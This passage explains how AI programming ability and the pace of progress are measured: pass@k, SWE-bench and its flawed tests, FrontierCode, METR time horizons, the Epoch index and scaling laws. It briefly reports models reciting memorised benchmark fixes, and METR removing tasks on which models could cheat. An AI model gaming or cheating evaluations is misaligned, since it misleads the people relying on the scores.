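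The problems vary widely in difficulty. OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on code, had a 90% chance of writing a correct program to add one to every number in a list. Its chance was 17% for a program to add up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% for one to unscramble text whose letters had been rotated in groups of three.

Because a model draws its tokens at random, it may fail a problem once and solve it the next time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Making exactly $k$ attempts and checking them gives a result that depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues therefore made a larger number of attempts, $n = 200$, counted the correct ones, $c$, and calculated

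$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes five attempts and two are right. There are 10 ways to choose two attempts from five, and 3 of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Pass@1 is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. The benchmark score is the average pass@$k$ over all the problems.

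With one attempt at each problem, GPT-3 solved 0% and Codex 28.8%. With 100 attempts, Codex solved 70.2%, but this counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes the tests. A user who has no tests usually can't tell which attempt is right. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Codex with extra training on short functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 44.5% when they chose the attempt with the highest probability under the model, and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose.

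Models then quickly got better at solving problems on the first attempt. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a pass@1 of 47.0% for code-davinci-002, which OpenAI released in 2022, and 69.5% for Phind-CodeLlama-34B, an open model from 2023. With one attempt per problem, the open model solved about as many problems as Codex had with a hundred attempts two years earlier. By mid-2024, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta scored between 89% and 92%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, which gives such scores a standard error of more than two points, so the benchmark was saturated about three years after its release.

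### Code in the training text

OpenAI did not train GPT-3 to program, yet Chen and colleagues noticed that it could write simple programs from English descriptions. It could do this because some of the web pages that language models learn from contain code. Programmers often put an English description at the top of a function, so a model that learns to predict the next token in such code also learns to turn descriptions into code. ELMo was trained on news sentences, which contained no code.

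Comparisons between models support this explanation. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Codex, which had the same size and design but was trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, solved 28.8%. GPT-J, an open model half as large, had no special training in programming, but about 8% of its pretraining text was code, and it solved 11.4%.

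Skill with English seems to have mattered less. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from starting as a GPT model that had already learned English. It learned faster but ended up no better than a network trained on code from scratch, possibly because there was so much code to learn from.

### Faults in real programs

HumanEval tests standalone functions, but most programming involves changing an existing program, and much of the work is finding where to make the change. *SWE-bench* (2023) tests this with 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each problem starts with an issue, a user's report of a fault or missing feature, that someone has since resolved. The model receives the issue and the whole program from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

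One issue concerns Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, which accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. A person fixed this by changing one symbol in each of two patterns that check usernames. A model's patch succeeds only if it passes every test in two sets, which the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed, as a test that tried a username with a line break would. Tests in the second set already pass on the old code, and they are run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else, such as the handling of ordinary names.

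In October 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. OpenAI then had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024, it released 500 that seemed clear and fair as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. GPT-4o, for example, solved about 16% of the original problems and 33% of the verified ones.

| Date | Model | Version | Solved |
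|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 2% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33% |
| Early 2025 | Leading models | Verified | 40% to 52% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified | 75% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 81% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 95% |

Part of the rise came from the software around the models. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself with its own agent software. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, scores improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded this software and allowed the models more tokens.

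### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

That same month, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it advised other developers to do the same.

One reason was that some tests reject correct patches. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For a problem in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests require a function named "get_annotation". The issue never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another case, the original patch repaired three faults and the tests check all three, but the model was given the report of only one.

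OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the Django username problem and the exact replacement patterns when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced other fixes from short hints.

OpenAI had a possible motive for abandoning the test, since its GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, slightly behind Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, according to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). But anyone can inspect the flawed tests, and a later score supports the criticism. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model that solved all the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (van Weelie, 2026). If that score covers all 500 problems,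 the model failed only 25 and must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. It could have guessed some unstated details from each project's conventions, but memory of the published fixes probably helped. Epoch AI, which had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its problems come partly from companies' private code and partly from projects whose licences discourage developers from training on them. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports early top scores of about 23%, at a time when the best models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The new problems are also harder, so leaks explain only part of the gap.

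Models have become much better at repairing unfamiliar programs, though. The data company Snowflake built a similar test from 65 changes its engineers had made to its own code, nearly all in a private collection of 43 million lines. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that the best agent, running Anthropic's Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three attempts. Agents succeeded in 55% of attempts at changes that spanned Java and C++, compared with 80% for Java alone. Snowflake selected changes that came with enough tests, which may have favoured well-specified work.

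### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers look for more than whether a patch passes the tests. In a study from March 2026, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Because of the 68% rate for human patches, the researchers divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%.

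Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not fix the fault. The study measured only first drafts, because each model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. Across the models, which were released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the approval rate also seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. When the researchers counted only the models that had led the field at release, that difference shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error.

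*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, based on maintainers' standards. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task they listed blockers, which are faults that would make them refuse a change, and lesser points of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change scores the weighted share of the listed points that it satisfies. Programs check most of the points, and a language model judges matters such as readability. One check takes the tests written by the model being evaluated and runs them on the old, faulty code. They must fail there, because a test that passes on the old code cannot detect the fault.

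In one task, the model had to send every warning in a C++ program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first lines would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero.

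Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness. For example, if an issue describes a fault in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same fault, the model should repair both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not reported | 49.1% |
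| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points on version 1.1 to 28 on the harder version 2.0. The November score for Fable 5.2 comes from Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*.

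The share of acceptable changes is at least as high as the score, because an unacceptable change always scores zero and an acceptable one can score less than full marks. Fable 5.2 therefore cleared every blocker in at least 49% of its attempts. People may not get a perfect score either, since maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches in the earlier study. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which guards against leaks but also stops outsiders from checking for flawed tests like those in SWE-bench Verified.

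When models reach 50% on a benchmark depends on which tasks it includes. Claude Opus 4.8 had already scored 51.8% on the full first version of FrontierCode in June 2026, but only 13.4% on its 50 hardest tasks.

Large programs can be easier for models than small changes if the requirements are explicit. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and the new program must reproduce the original's output exactly. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The model may have seen gotree's code in training, and no model could rebuild the largest programs. Still, the closely related Opus 4.8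 failed the far smaller warning task because of a requirement nobody had written down.

### Share of the code and share of the work

Models now write much of the code that companies use. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By June 2026 Lu and colleagues described AI-generated code as becoming the dominant way to produce finished software. Snowflake says that its engineers write more and more of their code with agents.

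The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much of people's work it has taken over, partly because the total amount of code can grow. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and a model now adds 900 lines of tests and trial versions that nobody would have written before. The model writes 90% of the code but has taken over none of the engineer's work. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such projects increase AI's share of the code without replacing work people would have done.

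Engineers also spend time on work other than writing code, such as deciding what to build and reviewing one another's changes. If writing code takes 10 hours of a 40-hour week and a model does 90% of it, the model saves 9 hours, or 22.5% of the week, minus the time someone spends checking the result. Counting lines of code can also understate what a model contributes. The Django username fix changed only two symbols, but a model that finds such a fault could save an engineer hours of searching.

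## Measuring the pace of progress on a single scale

GPT-2 would almost certainly have scored zero on SWE-bench. Seven years later, Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified. These two scores don't show how fast models improved in between, because a benchmark separates models only while they are in the middle of its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks fail to separate models at the bottom as well as when they saturate at the top, since a bad model and a much worse one both get 0%. Models also cross the middle quickly, taking about two years on GPQA.

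Ten points on MMLU and ten points on GPQA are different amounts of progress, so researchers need a common unit to join the curve for one test to the curve for the next. The evaluation group METR uses the time a human expert needs for a task. Epoch AI works out how hard each test is from the scores of models that took more than one test.

### Level, rate and acceleration

A model's level is how much it can do at one moment. The rate of progress is how fast the best models' level rises, and progress accelerates if that rate goes up. A new model that scores far above its predecessor is evidence about the level. Estimating a rate requires several models spread over a year or more, and showing that the rate has changed requires even more.

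The answer also depends on the unit. Suppose the best models can do one-hour tasks in one year, two-hour tasks in the next and four-hour tasks in the year after. Progress is accelerating if we count in hours, because the yearly gain grows from one to two, but it is constant if we count in doublings, at one a year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims about speed need an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. It finds no such scale for AI. This is a good objection to the claim that AI in general is accelerating, but it has less force against narrower claims, such as that the doubling time on one stated measure has become shorter.

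### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a predicted 50% chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure using 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of the tasks are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the rest take from one minute to 30 hours.

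| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies about 30 times as fast | 8 hours |

METR measured how long tasks take humans by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average and timing more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, so a single slow worker has less influence than in an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable timings for them.

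Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers fit this curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $\sigma$ is the same function used to train InstructGPT's reward model. For each model, $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted so that the curve matches its successes and failures as closely as possible. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $p$ is 0.5, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

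If a hypothetical model has an $h$ of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 1, the formula with natural logarithms simplifies to $p = h/(h+t)$.

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 60/64 = 94% |
| 15 minutes | 60/75 = 80% |
| 60 minutes | 60/120 = 50% |
| 4 hours | 60/300 = 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is an hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon. If $\beta$ were 0.6, the curve would fall more gently, and a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of six minutes.

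METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates with new results, corrects several misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

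### The 2025 results

Kwa and colleagues tested models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each leading model's announcement date. The slope corresponds to a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year, and the interval gives a range of 2.9-fold to 4.6-fold.

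Comparing only the two extreme models gives a rough check. The increase from 2 seconds to 110 minutes is 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings, over the 2,253 days between their announcements, which is one doubling every 193 days. The fitted line rises a little more slowly because o3 lies above it.

The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled at practically the same rate, every 204 days. The gap can be wider for a single model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, nearly eleven times shorter and about the same as older models. Someone who needed a job done correctly four times out of five would have seen little of the progress measured at the 50% level.

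Part of the growth came from models learning to recover from mistakes. The METR team read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so twice. o1 gave up too early more often than GPT-4, 16 times compared with 8, though its failures were on harder tasks.

This curve begins with GPT-2 in February 2019 and does not include ELMo. METR's tasks require a model to give an answer or take an action. ELMo needed a second program for that, so the result would have measured ELMo and that program together. Testers could also have compared the probabilities that ELMo's forward half gave to the four file names, but ELMo was trained on news, which contained little about shell scripts. Extending the trend back a year from GPT-2 gives a horizon of about 0.6 seconds, which isn't meaningful because the shortest task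 in the suite takes a second.

### What changed when METR changed the tasks

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing descriptions, faulty scoring and tasks on which models could cheat. METR retested 14 models, but not GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the new figure for the whole period since 2019 reuses their old results.

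| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The original suite's figure of 196 days is shorter than the 2025 paper's 207 days because METR had since added models released up to November 2025.

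The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth because METR changed the tasks. On the new suite, the horizon of the first version of GPT-4 dropped from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. The horizon therefore doubled 6.5 times between those two models by the new estimates, up from 5.7 times by the old ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

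The estimated rate also depends on the benchmark. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the human times for SWE-bench are too short for the easier problems. Those times are estimates for engineers who already know the code, which may help most on small fixes.

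For most purposes, the doubling time is still more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR had picked tasks that are unusually hard for models, every horizon would be too short by a similar factor, and the doubling time would hardly change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by treating the human times as uncertain. METR had discarded failed human attempts, which were nearly half of all attempts on the longer tasks. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. No one has yet tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could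 make the doubling time wrong too.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relation from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one, while difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

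### Running out of long tasks

Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks that it usually fails. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of 12 hours for the model, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because the results do little to constrain it. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, its success rate could fall to 50% at lengths just beyond them or far beyond them.

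The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the rate of one doubling every 131 days. The estimate for GPT-5.2, the leading model two months earlier, was half that for Opus 4.6, so the time horizon appeared to have doubled in two months. Lee accepts that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models but concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical accident.

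More long tasks would narrow such intervals, but they are expensive to time, and METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Expanding the suite lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

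The AI critic Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at the 50% level and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%. With a $\beta$ of 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, and the suite has tasks both shorter and longer than that. His point is weaker at 95%, because Kwa and colleagues could not measure very high success rates with confidence using their limited set of tasks. METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

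METR's next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 with new results for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. It also reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. The article says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is close to Time Horizon 1.1's figure of 131 days since 2023, but the original paper's figure was about seven months.

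### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not depend on timing people. The method of Ho and colleagues, on which it rests, estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, from the scores alone. It assumes that

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply that benchmark separates models. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This resembles METR's formula, and both borrow from the statistics that exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. METR takes the difficulty of a task from human working time, whereas the index infers it from how well models did.

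A small invented example shows how the method compares two models that never took the same test. Let $\alpha_b$ be 1 for both tests.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

A model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty, 88% when its ability is 2 units higher, and 12% when its ability is 2 units lower. The old model is therefore level with the easy test, and the middle model is 2 units above it. The new model is level with the hard test, which is 2 units above the middle model, so the new model is 4 units more able than the old one.

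With dozens of benchmarks and many models, the links between tests overlap, so one odd score matters less. The method can still go wrong if answers to a test leaked into the training data of the models that connect it to the others. It also gives each model a single number, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at reading pictures can get the same score as one that is fair at both. Epoch AI fixed the scale's arbitrary zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more able. Differences between scores can be compared if the formula is right, but a ten-point gain does not translate directly into working hours.

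Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 8 points a year until the pace increased to about 15 during 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures, including the index, for a speed-up and found clear acceleration in several, at about the time the first reasoning models came out. It also notes that the speed-up may be limited to fields such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

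Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the index in November 2026 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Mythos Preview went past what METR's time-horizon tasks could measure, but Marcus cites a graph on which it is close to the index's existing trend. The two measures may differ because the index covers more subjects, so an exceptional gain in software counts for less.

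### Perplexity as a third scale

Perplexity can also compare many generations of models, provided they all predict the same text. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity (the average log loss) of its models after pretraining alone. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. METR's *Novedades*, its list of updates in Spanish, describes the fall since early 2026 as several times faster than that of 2022 to 2025.

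While the perplexity series was flat, the time horizon grew about 90-fold, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. The perplexity series misses nearly all of that growth, since it leaves out any gains from training on preferences and checkable problems. It is therefore a poor measure of overall ability, though it may be a good measure of pretraining.

The graph's shape is also open to doubt. OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of text that the models had not seen in training, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also switched to a different set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the switch, the graph could understate progress in 2024.

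### Whether progress has accelerated

All three scales show large gains since GPT-4, and none shows a recent slowdown. Time horizons have also grown beyond METR's software tasks. METR's *Investigación*, a list of its research, describes a July 2025 study of nine benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving. Time horizons generally grew at rates similar to a doubling every seven months, though their lengths differed widely between fields.

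The evidence for a speed-up around 2024 is good, at least on tasks with checkable answers. In the 2025 paper, o3 was already further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain ($p$ = 0.006). *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that only six data points then supported a faster rate since 2024. Later models were also above the old trend, however, and Epoch AI's index, which uses different tests and doesn't rely on how long tasks take humans, rose faster from 2024 too.

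Two details weaken the case somewhat. First, on METR's original tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 overlaps heavily with the one for the whole period since 2019. The two intervals separate only with the new suite, where their nearest ends are a day apart (161 and 162 days). Second, the horizon rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 40 minutes for the full version of o1 that December. Most of that rise falls in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult, so it may exaggerate how much models improved.

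Measuring only growth above 30 minutes avoids this problem. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every 100 days. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be about 150 days, still well below the long-run trend of 207 days. This calculation ignores the error in o1's estimate, but only a large error specific to o1 would remove the difference.

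Evidence from public models does not establish that progress sped up a second time during 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that anyone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, with no other change in its rate, but thinks that unreleased models rule this out. By one index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A jump and an acceleration look the same when only the newest model is above the earlier trend line. Later models would follow a higher line with the same slope after a jump, but a steeper line after an acceleration. Telling a jump from an acceleration takes several more models, measured on tasks long enough for the models to fail.

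## What the gains came from: computing power, better methods and data

Since 2018, developers have used far more computing power to train language models, found better methods, and gathered more and better text. Until about 2023, the extra computing power probably contributed most, though only because transformers could make good use of it. Since 2024, a large share of the gains has come from further training after pretraining and from letting models reason at length.

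### Counting compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives a good estimate for most language models:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For each token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

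Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on just over 15 trillion tokens, so the rule puts its training compute at 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rule also suggests a mistake in Epoch AI's table, which lists ELMo's training compute as 3.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. ELMo had 93.6 million parameters and made ten passes through 0.8 billion words, so the rule gives 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, over a thousand times as much. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) puts the figure at 3.3 × 10¹⁸. This has the same leading digits as Epoch AI's entry, which therefore probably has the wrong exponent. The table below uses the *ELECTRA* figure for ELMo and Epoch AI's figures for the rest.

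| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of ELMo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | February 2018 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 |
| BERT (larger version) | October 2018 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 85 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 580 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 94,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 150 million |

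Some of these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Clark and colleagues put GPT-1's training compute at 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate "low-precision", and it has published two figures for GPT-4.5 that differ by more than a factor of three. Errors of this size matter little when the overall increase is 150-million-fold.

From ELMo to Grok 4, training compute grew nearly 13-fold a year, but this exaggerates the trend because ELMo was small for its time. Google's 2016 translation system had used 2,000 times as much compute as ELMo. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of about 5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

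Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. Some of the money paid for longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

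### What ten times more compute buys

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results. Formulas of this kind are known as scaling laws:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the average log loss in natural logarithms, so perplexity is $e^L$. $E$ is the loss that even the best possible model would have, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from training on too little text. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data.

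Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3 and a model starts with the values in the first column of numbers below. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Because compute is proportional to $N \times D$, ten times more compute allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. Each error term then shrinks by a factor of $3.2^{0.3}$, or 1.41.

| | At the start | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
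|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Error from too few parameters | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Error from too little text | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Total loss | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.85 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining avoidable error, so each removes less than the one before. Steady improvement therefore requires compute to keep multiplying.

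Real models behave much like this, though the rate varies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the avoidable loss in Hoffmann's experiments fell in proportion to $C^{-0.154}$, so ten times more compute removed 30% of it. In their own experiments, which used different text and tokens, the exponent was 0.093 and the reduction only 19%. The formula predicts loss, but not which tasks a model with that loss can do.

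### Larger models or more text

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they advised training a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3. Its 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute imply that it was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

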